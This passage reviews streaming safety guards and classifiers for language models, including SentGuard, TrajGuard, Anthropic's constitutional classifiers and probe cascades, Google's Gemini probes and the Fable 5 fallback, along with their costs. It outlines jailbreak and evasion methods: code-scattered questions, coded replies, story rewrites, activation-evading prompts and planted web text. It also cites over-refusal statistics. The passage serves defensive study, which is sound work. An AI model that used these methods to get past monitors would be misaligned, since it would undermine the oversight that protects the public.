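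Yu and colleagues built StreamSafe, a set of about 62,000 complete and partial conversations labelled safe, uncertain or unsafe. In each harmful reply, the annotation marks the first sentence with unsafe evidence. The researchers took up to two fragments from before that sentence and labelled them safe. They labelled the next few fragments and the complete reply unsafe. The training data therefore contains many pairs of texts that differ by only a sentence or two but have opposite labels.

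SentGuard is a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters that writes its verdict as text, followed by a short explanation. It first learned from complete conversations and then from a combined objective:

L = L_full + λ·L_sent, with λ = 4

Both terms penalise the model for giving a low probability to the correct annotation. L_full covers complete replies and L_sent covers fragments, which count four times as much. On WildGuardTest, a collection of prompts with replies, training on fragments raised the share of harmful replies that the guard caught within two sentences from 61.3% to 88.7%.

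The software stops a reply at the first unsafe verdict. The tests used a strict mode in which "uncertain" also counts as unsafe. These are averages over five collections, including StreamSafe:

| Guard | Harmful replies caught within two sentences | Harmless replies stopped at any point |
|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 90.5% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8 billion parameters | 69.6% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3Guard for complete text, 8 billion parameters | 77.9% | 18.5% |
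| WildGuard | 80.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5, with instructions only | 66.3% | 17.8% |

GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, did poorly on both measures, so a more capable model isn't automatically a better streaming guard. Yu and colleagues tested their own method, SentGuard, which has an advantage on StreamSafe because its training examples come from the same source. When StreamSafe is excluded from the results, SentGuard still leads Qwen3Guard-Stream by 90.7% to 77.8%, with about 8% false alarms for each. SentGuard and the ordinary Qwen3Guard score almost the same on complete replies, 88.7 and 88.5, so SentGuard's advantage is in judging early.

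SentGuard stopped harmful replies after processing between 5% and 27% of their tokens, depending on the collection. This avoided generating between 64 and 451 tokens per reply.

One call takes 36 milliseconds on average. At that speed, a model of this size can write at most about nine tokens, so the measurement probably ends with the verdict and leaves out the explanation. Yu and colleagues then simulated a 160-token reply with 16 sentences. Pausing the target model for every check adds 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds. If the checks run while the target model writes, the added time is

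(M − 1) × max(0, D − w) + D

where M is the number of sentences, D is the time per check and w is the time the target model takes to write a sentence. At 20 tokens per second, w is 500 milliseconds, so only the last check adds anything, and the reply finishes 36 milliseconds late. The same holds up to 160 tokens per second. At 320, w falls to about 31 milliseconds and every check runs slightly over. The paper reports an added 102.5 milliseconds for that speed, although the formula gives 107.

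The simulation gives every sentence the same length, so it leaves out the brief pauses that would occur on a fast system when a short phrase such as "In that case," takes less time to write than to check. The measure also covers only the end of the reply, which leaves out the delay at the start. At 20 tokens per second, the first words appear after about 0.54 seconds instead of 0.05, because the first sentence has to be completed and checked before it is shown.

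### TrajGuard: reading the target model's own activations

All four of these guards are language models that the operator has to run beside the target model. TrajGuard, by Liu and colleagues, avoids this by using activations that the target model already computes. It checks them for a drift that the team found in successful jailbreaks. This drift can occur even when the activations for the prompt look harmless.

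The method needs no training of weights, but the operator has to prepare reference data for each target model. Liu and colleagues ran 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions through the model and recorded the activations at eight layers. For each layer, they calculated the centre and spread of both groups. During a reply, the software scores each token as

r = distance to the harmless centre − distance to the harmful centre

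The distances take the spread of each group into account, so a deviation counts for less in a direction where the group varies a lot. A positive r means that the activations are closer to the harmful group. The software averages r over the last eight tokens, leaving out extreme values, and then over the eight layers. It smooths the result with

p (new) = 0.8 × p (old) + 0.2 × average r

The guard model raises an alarm when p stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row. Liu and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.5% of the scores from harmless replies exceed it.

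When the alarm goes off, the software pauses the reply and sends the target model a separate prompt to classify the request and the partial reply as safe or unsafe. If the answer is "unsafe", the reply stops. Otherwise, the software resets p to zero and the model continues. The method relies on self-evaluation, as RAIN does, but uses it only when the activations look suspicious. On ordinary requests, this check ran 6 times per 100 replies.

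Both stages are necessary. Without the second, false alarms on harmless requests rose by 18.4 percentage points over the undefended model. Without the first, the software had to query the model every 40 tokens, which added 750 milliseconds per reply instead of 190.

Liu and colleagues tested 12 kinds of jailbreak on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and report an average defence rate of 95%. This is the share of attacks that failed, and it includes those that would have failed without a defence. The attack success rate fell from an average of about 65% to 5%, which means that TrajGuard stopped roughly 92% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. On the larger Qwen3-32B, 5% of attacks succeeded. (The text gives this as 0.05%, but the table lists 0.05 as a fraction.)

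Most stops came after 18 to 33 tokens, which the user can read unless the operator holds them back. Stopping the fiction-based DeepInception attack took 86 tokens on average. The tests cut replies off at a fixed length (Liu and colleagues give 128 tokens as an example), so harm that would have appeared later in a long story could have gone uncounted.

The measured delay was 5.2 milliseconds per token on Vicuna 7B. The other test's 190 milliseconds per reply would match this only if replies averaged about 37 tokens, so the two measurements probably used different conditions. On XSTest, false refusals rose by 1.5 percentage points, but Vicuna already refused 37% of its harmless requests without the defence.

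TrajGuard needs the model's activations at every step, so a company can use it on its own model or on one with public weights, but not on a model it reaches only through another company's service. SCM, Qwen3Guard-Stream, StreamGuard and SentGuard need only the text, so a customer could add them to any service that streams its replies.

An attacker who knows the weights and the reference data could look for prompts that keep the activations near the harmless centre. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this but did not test it. The second stage can also fail, because the target model may classify its own harmful text as safe. When the researchers replaced its verdict with that of a Qwen3Guard model they had trained on similar attacks, DeepInception's success rate fell from 16% to zero on Vicuna and from 19% to 6% on Mistral 7B. At least some of the attacks that succeeded under the target model's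 verdict had therefore triggered the alarm, but the target model had classified the output as safe.

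## Classifiers that screen commercial models

Anthropic uses classifiers to check replies from its commercial model, Claude, as they stream. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version. An input classifier checks the prompt, and an output classifier scores the reply at every token and can halt it. Both are retrained Claude models that screen only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

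### Training a classifier from written rules

The rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution, list forbidden and permitted subjects in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes producing a nerve agent and turning it into an aerosol. The permitted list includes school chemistry and the chemistry of cooking. It also includes requests that are harmful in other ways, such as how to make a fake ID, because this classifier screens only for chemical weapons.

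Sharma and colleagues turn the rules into training data in four steps:

1. A Claude model without safety training writes requests on each subject and answers them, and another model removes any accidental refusals.
2. Software makes variants of these examples by translating them, rephrasing them or wrapping them in known jailbreaks.
3. A language model invents further attacks from descriptions of existing ones.
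4. The researchers add harmless requests that contractors had written.

To cover a new threat, Anthropic can edit the rules and generate new data, without collecting examples by hand.

At each token, a small added layer in the output classifier produces p, the estimated probability that the whole reply is harmful. The software stops the reply if p exceeds a threshold. Training minimises

L = λ·L_next + Σ BCE(y, p)

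where y is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one, BCE is the binary cross-entropy that StreamGuard also uses, and the sum covers every token. L_next is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, and λ sets its weight.

Every fragment therefore gets the label of its finished reply, a scheme that StreamGuard avoids by using rollouts. Sharma and colleagues modify the scheme by gradually replacing each p, as training proceeds, with the highest p up to that token. If three tokens score 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the third eventually counts as 0.7, because a reply halted at the second token can't resume.

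### What the first tests found

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a field. The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on ten questions. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten that were even half as detailed as an unguarded model's. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical to deploy.

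One reported attack seemed to succeed because a software error let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had correctly flagged the harmful text.

Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps. In their simple model, a novice completes a step 95% of the time with a detailed answer and 50% of the time with a partial one. The best tester's results correspond to detailed answers for 60% of the steps and partial answers for the rest, which gives an average success rate of 77% per step. The chance of completing 50 steps is 7.7% if every answer is detailed, but about 0.0002% at the tester's average rate. Real steps aren't independent or equally difficult, and the researchers present the calculation only as an illustration.

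They then built a more practical version, in which classifiers based on the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku guarded the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet against chemical-weapons requests. In an automated test with 5,681 jailbreak attempts of kinds left out of the training data, the classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to less than 5%. On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. The human testers had not attacked this version.

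The automated test used finished replies, so Sharma and colleagues separately checked whether the classifier stops a reply early enough. Of 10,000 attack outputs, the system blocked 96.7%. In 117 cases (1.17%), the text written before the halt was already harmful. Including the 3.3% that the system didn't block, up to about 4.5% of the attempts could have given an attacker harmful text.

### How Anthropic estimated the overhead

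The paper gives the overhead of this version as 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues didn't time it on a server. They took 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, counted the tokens that each model would read and write, and multiplied the counts by Anthropic's prices. The average exchange had 19,323 tokens of input, which includes the earlier conversation, and 607 tokens of output. At the list prices of the time, the calculation is:

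| Work | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet reads the input | 19,323 | $3.00 | 5.80 cents |
| Sonnet writes the reply | 607 | $15.00 | 0.91 cents |
| Input classifier reads the input | 19,323 | $0.80 | 1.55 cents |
| Output classifier reads the reply | 607 | $0.80 | 0.05 cents |

The classifiers add 1.59 cents to a cost of 6.71 cents, an increase of about 23.8%, which matches the published figure apart from rounding. Nearly all of the increase comes from reading the input a second time. Screening the reply adds less than one percentage point.

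That share is probably too low. It was calculated as if the output classifier read the whole reply at once, but in use the classifier reads one token at a time, which is slower. If each token it reads cost as much as a token Haiku writes ($4 per million), the total overhead would be about 27%. The estimate covers only money, not added latency.

### Judging a reply together with its prompt

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two kinds of attack that got past the separate classifiers. In the first, the attacker scatters the words of a forbidden question through a computer program and asks the model to assemble and answer it. In the second, the attacker has the model reply in coded language. In the paper's example, a riddle calls hydrochloric acid "winter's breath", so the answer looks harmless to a classifier that doesn't receive the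 prompt.

Such disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. Under two attacks of this type, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The large gap between these results suggests that an attacker could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then each new batch of the reply in the context of that prompt. It needed about 50% more computation than the earlier pair of classifiers, because a Haiku-sized model replaced the smaller one that had read the replies. This increase is hard to reconcile with the 2025 estimate, in which reading the replies accounted for only 3% of the overhead. Reading a reply as it streams probably takes much more computation than that estimate assumed.

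### Cascades

To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade, in which a cheap classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to an expensive classifier. The average cost is

C = c₁ + f·c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the first check, c₂ is the cost of the second, and f is the share of exchanges that the first check escalates. Suppose the first check adds 0.1% to the cost of a reply, the second adds 20%, and the first escalates 5% of exchanges. The average overhead is then 0.1% + 5% × 20% = 1.1%, compared with 20% if the expensive classifier read everything.

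Many false alarms are acceptable in the first check because it escalates exchanges rather than refusing them. Its misses matter more, since the second classifier never receives an exchange that the first one passes. If the first check catches 99% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those it receives, the cascade catches 94%. The operator should therefore set the first threshold low and accept a higher f. An attacker can also increase the compute by sending prompts that always trigger the second check, each of which would add 20.1% in the example.

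In Anthropic's first cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed about 10% of traffic to it. By the formula, the cascade used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. The first classifier accounted for 77% of this total, so the best way to save more was to find one that used less compute.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's cascade first uses a fast classifier to decide whether the text concerns a dangerous topic such as biology. If it does, a second classifier that uses more compute judges the text. Harmless biology lessons also reach the second classifier, so f, the fraction of text sent to it, depends heavily on what users ask about.

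### Probes on Claude's activations

The first check, which took less computation, was a linear probe on the target model's activations. At each token, the probe multiplies every activation by a learned weight and adds the results. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

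Cunningham and colleagues change the usual training in two ways. They average the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger an alarm. They also weight each position's penalty in proportion to eᶻ, where z is the averaged score, so the positions with the highest scores count most.

Suppose an exchange has three positions with scores of −2, 0 and 3, where a positive score means "probably harmful". The third position gets about 95% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the weighted penalty is 0.09, compared with 0.96 for an ordinary average, so the probe can give the harmless opening of a harmful reply a low score without much penalty. The penalty rises from 1.29 to 2.92 if the exchange is harmless, because that one high score would have caused a false alarm in use. This weighting addresses the problem with labelling every fragment by its finished reply, and it needs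 no rollouts.

The probe missed about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, nearly matching the Haiku-based classifier. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, partly because their mistakes overlap less than those of two separate classifiers. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

In the final system, the probe scores every exchange on Claude Sonnet 4.5. If that score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

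### The compute and refusal figures

| System | Compute compared with the first row | Serious vulnerabilities found | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

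Cunningham and colleagues report each system's compute relative to the earlier classifiers, not to the target model. If the earlier classifiers' overhead was 23.7%, the final system's is 3.5% of that, or about 0.8%. This figure is rough because the 23.7% was estimated from prices and applies to an older pair of classifiers.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, in which the system scored real queries without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. Some of the queries the system would have refused may have been real attempts to get help with weapons, so the rate of false refusals could be lower.

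The paper compares this rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but the two measure different things. The older figure is an increase in refusals per conversation, for a chemical-weapons classifier. Cunningham and colleagues' version of the earlier system refused 0.073% of live traffic, so the improvement over that system is much smaller than the paper's comparison suggests. Two of the intermediate systems refused less traffic than the final one.

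The evidence on robustness is also weaker than the rates suggest. A serious vulnerability here is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Even if the final system had been no better than the separate classifiers, testers would have found at most one such vulnerability in 198,000 queries about 12% of the time. The questions and rewards changed between tests. No tester in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the first cascade that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

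### Google's probes for Gemini

Google uses probes on its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested these probes only on prompts, so the probes act before the model starts its reply and can't stop it partway through.

Long prompts were the main difficulty for Kramár and colleagues. A prompt to Gemini can contain a million tokens, and averaging the scores of all its tokens can hide a short harmful request. If 30 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt score 10 and the rest score −1, the average is still almost exactly −1. Kramár and colleagues therefore average the scores over windows of ten tokens, with learned weights, and take the highest window average, which is 10 in this example.

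| Judge | Harmless coding prompts flagged | Attacks in very long prompts missed | Attacks spread over several turns missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 1.1% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Probe with the highest window | 0.7% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with instructions | 0.3% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The windows nearly solved the problem of length, even though the researchers trained the probe only on short prompts. The windows did little against attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

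The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language-model judges. In Google's cascade, the probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and Gemini judges the cases in between. Anthropic's probe can clear an exchange alone but can't refuse one. When Google's cascade passed 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, it made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error are wide. The paper also reports a cascade that beats Flash at about one fiftieth of its cost. By the cost formula, passing on 8% of cases would cost about one twelfth as much as using Flash alone, so the lower figure presumably comes from a setting that passes on fewer or shorter prompts.

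Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed probes that Google has deployed in versions of Gemini for the public.

### Replacing the model instead of refusing

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a different kind of veto, in which a less capable model answers requests that the safeguards flag. At launch, that model was Claude Opus 4.8. According to The Context's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave, with some safeguards removed, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

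Replacing Fable with Opus makes sense when the danger comes from the model's ability. Opus has its own safeguards, and if it answers a harmful request, it can give less help than Fable could. A user with a harmless request still gets an answer, though possibly a worse one. Because a false alarm does less damage this way than if the request were refused, the operator can accept more false alarms.

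Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, explain the fallback procedure for developers who connect their own software to Claude. If the classifier blocks a request before any output, Opus writes the whole reply. If it blocks partway through, the software keeps the text already written and Opus continues from there. The software doesn't rewind, so any harmful text that reached the user stays. Opus may also continue in the same direction as the earlier text, but the guide reports no test of how often this happens.

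Later turns of the conversation stay with Opus because the flagged text remains in the history and would trigger the classifier again. Developers have to turn on this fallback for every request, or the user gets a refusal.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results. Text that the user didn't type can therefore cause a switch to another model. Someone could presumably downgrade other people's answers by putting suspicious text on a web page.

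A switch also means processing the conversation twice, because Opus can't use Fable's key-value cache. At launch, Anthropic absorbed much of this cost. It didn't charge for input blocked before any output, and it charged for the conversation on Opus as if it were already cached. A 100,000-token conversation therefore cost the same as 10,000 ordinary input tokens, instead of at least 125,000. By September, Anthropic had begun charging for some kinds of blocked requests, including those on biology, to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards. Users therefore also pay for harmless requests of these kinds that the classifiers block by mistake.

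### From silent to visible switching

The launch caused a backlash over what users could see. The Context reported that the model card, but not the main announcement, mentioned interventions that limit the model without the user's knowledge. Constellation Research then reported that Anthropic had promised to make the switch to Opus visible. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5's Visible Fallback Is Live* dates the visible switch to the week of 11 June.

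Other accounts suggest that some switches were visible from the start. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, users received a message when the weaker model answered. The hidden limits were therefore probably separate from the fallback for biology and cybersecurity, and may have applied to AI development. Bricken and colleagues' guide, from 9 June, has no category for AI development, but Anthropic's later help page lists a few tasks in developing advanced language models among the requests that visibly fall back.

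Anthropic's own apps now show users a notice and a label naming the model that answered. Users can also turn switching off, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation. For developers, if the block comes before any output, the stream begins with Opus's answer, and they have to check the usage record to find out which model wrote it.

### How often requests fall back

Anthropic has given two figures for how often its classifiers intervene, and they refer to different systems. In its launch announcement for Fable 5, it said the safeguards intervened in less than 5% of sessions. Those safeguards were deliberately cautious and covered cybersecurity and nearly all of biology. The other figure, 0.05% of queries, comes from the Sonnet 4.5 trial in December 2025, where the classifiers looked only for help with weapons of mass destruction.

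Counting by session also raises the figure, because one flagged query marks the whole session. This can't explain the whole difference, since at 0.05% per query a session would need about 100 queries to have a 5% chance of a flag. Most of the difference probably comes from the wider range of subjects that the Fable safeguards block. The 0.05% figure is therefore a poor estimate for Fable 5.

An average over all sessions also hides how unevenly the false alarms fall. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, collected results from independent testers:

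- Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on a set of ten tests, recorded a fallback on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions.
- Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.
- On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the safeguards intervened in about 35% of tasks.

Vals AI measured the model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond as 93.18% when Opus answered the flagged questions and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure, which lowered the model's rank from 2nd to 94th. Opus must therefore have correctly answered about 38% of the questions, so the safeguards flagged at least that share. The benchmark consists of exam questions, and Sharma and colleagues had used questions from the same collection to look for false alarms.

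The fallback also makes it unclear which model a benchmark measures. Artificial Analysis published a combined score for Fable and Opus. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% on the tasks Fable completed alone and 17.6% on those that involved Opus. The software recorded the switch only in a log, so testers had to search for it. A combined score fairly measures what a customer gets, but it understates what Fable could do for someone who got past the classifiers.

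### Changes from August to November 2026

Anthropic knew that Fable 5's biology safeguards were too broad. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026), the company chose to block almost all biology queries rather than delay the model by weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

For the revision, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users can now ask Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms and school biology with far fewer interruptions. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, because the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons. Anthropic says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research.

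The 85% figure counts all biology fallbacks, so it doesn't show what share of the remaining fallbacks are mistakes. Anthropic also doesn't report how many jailbreaks the revised classifier stops compared with the old one. It says only that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research.

Anthropic has since extended the fallback to other models. Opus 5 uses a cascade like the one in Cunningham and colleagues' paper: a probe reads the activations on every request and passes anything it flags to a second model, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* give these replacements, as of autumn 2026:

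| Model the user chose | Flagged cybersecurity request goes to | Flagged biology request goes to |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback |

Opus 5 needs no biology fallback because Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could lead to serious harm. On Opus 5 and 5.5, the software blocks attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning instead of sending them to another model.

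The benchmark scores that Anthropic published for Fable 5.2 in November 2026 were measured with the safeguards on, unless otherwise noted. For cybersecurity and protein design, it listed scores for Mythos 5.2 instead. Researchers and security teams whose work triggers the classifiers can apply to verification programmes for less restrictive safeguards. For these users, Anthropic checks who is asking as well as screening the text with classifiers.

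## The running costs compared

The published overheads of these defences are in different units. Li and colleagues report RAIN's overhead as a ratio of running times, Hu and colleagues count wait tokens for CARE, and Anthropic compares its newest classifiers with its older ones. The models, hardware and prompts also differ.

| Design | Reported figure | Test conditions | What the figure omits |
|---|---|---|---|
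| RAIN | 3.8 to 4.4 times the running time | Models with 30 to 70 billion parameters, hardware not named | Smaller models and jailbreak prompts |
| Reset token | First useful word about 1 second later, 12% less useful output per second | Harmful prompts, one H100 chip | The wait if the operator holds back the reply until it is finished |
| CARE | 57 wait tokens on average | Qwen2.5-7B, direct questions | The guard's running time and memory |
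| SafeDecoding | 3% to 7% more time per token | Llama-2 and Vicuna | Memory for the expert, many simultaneous users |
| Voting panel | 10.8 times the price of an unchecked reply | GPT-3.5, one attack prompt | Waiting time |
| SentGuard | Reply complete 36 milliseconds late | Simulated 160-token reply | The guard's hardware, the wait for the first sentence |
| Anthropic's cascade with probe | 3.5% of the earlier classifiers' compute | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Compute relative to the target model, any delay |

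Even the ranking of SafeDecoding and CARE depends on what is counted. At 50 milliseconds per token, a 400-token reply takes 20 seconds, and SafeDecoding's 7% overhead adds 1.4 seconds. Of CARE's 57 wait tokens, 40 delay the first words, and only the other 17 delay the end of the reply, by about 0.9 seconds. If CARE's guard takes no time, CARE therefore finishes sooner than SafeDecoding but shows its first words later. However, CARE runs a 13-billion-parameter guard throughout the reply, while SafeDecoding runs its expert for two tokens.

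### A common account

The arithmetic a model performs is roughly proportional to its size and to the number of tokens it processes, whether it reads or writes them. The computation for one exchange, measured in tokens of the target model, is therefore about

C = P + T + D + r·J

- P is the length of the prompt and T the length of the delivered reply.
- D is the number of tokens the target model writes and the software discards.
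- J is the number of tokens the judge reads or writes.
- r is the judge's size divided by the target model's.

Without a defence, C is P + T. The formula leaves out memory and waiting time, which need separate figures.

Suppose a user sends a 100-token prompt, the target model writes 400 tokens, and a guard checks the reply every 20 tokens. The target model processes 500 tokens, and the guard runs 20 times. If the guard reprocesses the whole text at each check, it processes 120 tokens at the first check, 140 at the second and 500 at the last, for a total of 6,200. If it keeps its key-value cache, it processes 120 tokens at the first check and 20 at each later one, for a total of 500.

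With a guard as large as the target model, the exchange requires 13.4 times the undefended computation without the cache and 2 times with it. With a 0.6-billion-parameter guard and an 8-billion-parameter target, the figures are 1.93 and 1.08 times. A small guard that rereads everything because it has no cache can therefore require nearly as much computation as a full-sized guard with one.

Without a cache, the guard rereads more text as replies get longer. For an 800-token reply, it would read 20,400 tokens without a cache and 900 with one. An operator who can't keep the cache can reduce the rereading by checking less often. With a check every 100 tokens, the guard reads 1,400 tokens for the 400-token reply, but the model can write up to 100 tokens between checks.

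As with periodic self-checks, the guard can reuse its cache only if new text goes at the end. A 15-token closing question at each check would add 300 tokens over the 20 checks.

### Time and memory

On an idle chip, the cache reduces the guard's arithmetic much more than its running time. The guard reads a twelfth as many tokens but takes about half as long. In the earlier calculation, a model with 8 billion parameters needed 8 milliseconds to fetch its weights, however few tokens it read. Twenty short checks therefore take at least 0.16 seconds with the cache, compared with about 0.32 seconds without it. Both times are short compared with the 3.2 seconds the target model needs to write the reply.

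On a busy chip, many users' checks share each fetch, so the arithmetic and the twelvefold difference matter more. The difference can be easy to miss in a test with a single user.

For a typical 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, the cache takes 128 KiB of memory per token, or 62.5 MiB for the 500 tokens in the example. With 100 replies in progress, the guard's caches take up 6.1 GiB, in addition to 16 gigabytes for its weights.

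*HE-Guardrail* (2026) tested the guard model Llama Guard under homomorphic encryption, in which a server computes on text it can't read. The guard added no delay because it finished before the target model had written its 200 tokens, but it took about 140 GiB of memory and a second H200 chip. The operator could instead run both models on shared encrypted data, which needed no extra memory for that data but cut the number of requests per batch from sixteen to eight. Encryption makes everything larger and slower, so these numbers don't apply to ordinary services, but their operators face the same choice between buying another chip and serving fewer people on the one they have.

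### What other teams measured

Independent comparisons at least test several defences under the same conditions. The simplest is a count by Goren and colleagues of the extra model runs each defence needs:

| Defence | Extra runs | Extra language model |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDefense | 20 | Yes |
| SmoothLLM | 10 | No |
| Llama Guard | 2 | Yes |
| Self Defense | 2 | No |
| AlignTree (their own method) | 0 | No |

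SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, changes some characters in each, and has the target model answer them all before taking a majority vote.

In this count, a run that reads 500 tokens and returns one word is equal to a run that writes a long analysis, whatever the size of the model. AutoDefense needs ten times as many extra runs as Self Defense, but it took only about three times as long in the same team's timings. Those timings probably include writing the reply itself, which both defences need, and that would explain part of the difference. AlignTree's count is zero because it never runs a language model again, but it still runs small classifiers on the target model's activations, one for every two layers, and then 50 small decision trees.

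In their survey of guards, Wang and colleagues measured time and memory on Nvidia H800 chips. They defined memory overhead as the increase in peak memory use when a guard runs with the target model. SmoothLLM added none, Prompt Guard, a classifier with 86 million parameters, added almost none, and GuardReasoner added the most. GradSafe uses no second language model, but it needed more memory than several guards that are language models. It examines the target model's gradients (the numbers that training uses to adjust weights).

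The same guard always added more delay when it checked the reply than when it checked the prompt, because it had to wait for the reply. Some guards that checked prompts saved time under attack, because the model didn't have to answer blocked requests.

The survey is inconsistent about which guard is slowest. In its text, it is the version of GuardReasoner that reads prompts, but in its chart of normalised scores, the version that reads replies is slower. The survey also combines attack success, missed attacks, delay, memory and false refusals into one score with equal weights. Prompt Guard ranks first on this score, although it let through 59.7% of the attacks. An operator who cares mainly about security would have to change the weights before using the ranking.

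Yin and colleagues measured how much time defences added on Qwen2.5-72B, as a percentage of the time taken without a defence. SmoothLLM added 1,307%, so a reply took about 14 times as long. SelfDefend ran alongside the target model, so it added only 1.6% with its direct instruction and 6.7% with its intent instruction.

Other figures in the same test are harder to explain by the work the defence itself does. Adding a safety reminder to the prompt made replies take 22% longer, although reading a few more words takes very little time. The reminder may have led the model to write longer answers, or the difference may be noise from a sample of ten prompts. Three versions of Llama Guard added between 33% and 50%, but Yin and colleagues ran them through an outside service and everything else on their own server, so those percentages can't be compared with the rest.

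### Longer answers and shorter refusals

A defence also changes running time by changing the length of the reply. In *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) timed many defences on 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes images as well as text.

| Defence | Seconds per harmful request | Seconds per harmless request |
|---|---|---|
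| None | 3.51 | 3.56 |
| SafeDecoding | 3.33 | 3.80 |
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 3.10 | 3.76 |
| Safety training | 2.92 | 4.36 |
| Safety training and reminder | 1.89 | 4.34 |
| Asking the model for the request's intention first | 4.11 | 4.30 |

Most defences made harmful requests faster, because a refusal is shorter than an answer. Safety training combined with a reminder nearly halved the time.

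These times can be misleading as a measure of overhead because they also depend on how long the answers are. In the safety-training row, harmless requests took 22% longer, although training changes only the weights and adds no step at run time. The trained model presumably wrote longer answers. SafeDecoding's 7% increase on harmless requests matches the per-token increase that Xu and colleagues measured on Vicuna, but it could also partly reflect a change in answer length. Long and colleagues give no ranges for their averages, so small differences may be chance.

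SafeDecoding's faster refusals saved 0.18 seconds on each harmful request, but the method added 0.24 seconds to each harmless one. It would save time overall only if more than 57% of all requests were harmful. Goren and colleagues similarly argue that methods that run the model several times are especially wasteful where harmful prompts are rare.

### Many users at once

Most of these timings are a poor guide to a commercial service, where one chip handles many requests together. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, measured the effect of the number of users. They ran Qwen3-1.7B, which is about the size of a small guard model, on an Nvidia B300 chip. With one user, it wrote a token every 2.15 milliseconds and used 994 millijoules per token. With sixteen users, each waited 6.35 milliseconds between tokens, but the energy per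 token fell to 347 millijoules. Batch size alone can therefore make the same small model use almost three times as much energy per token in one test as in another.

Manohararajah and Thangarasa are developing a competing chip, so they have an interest in showing that the B300 is inefficient. They also attribute more than a millisecond per token to software and scheduling, however small the model is. If they're right, shrinking a guard that runs after every token eventually stops making it faster on such hardware.

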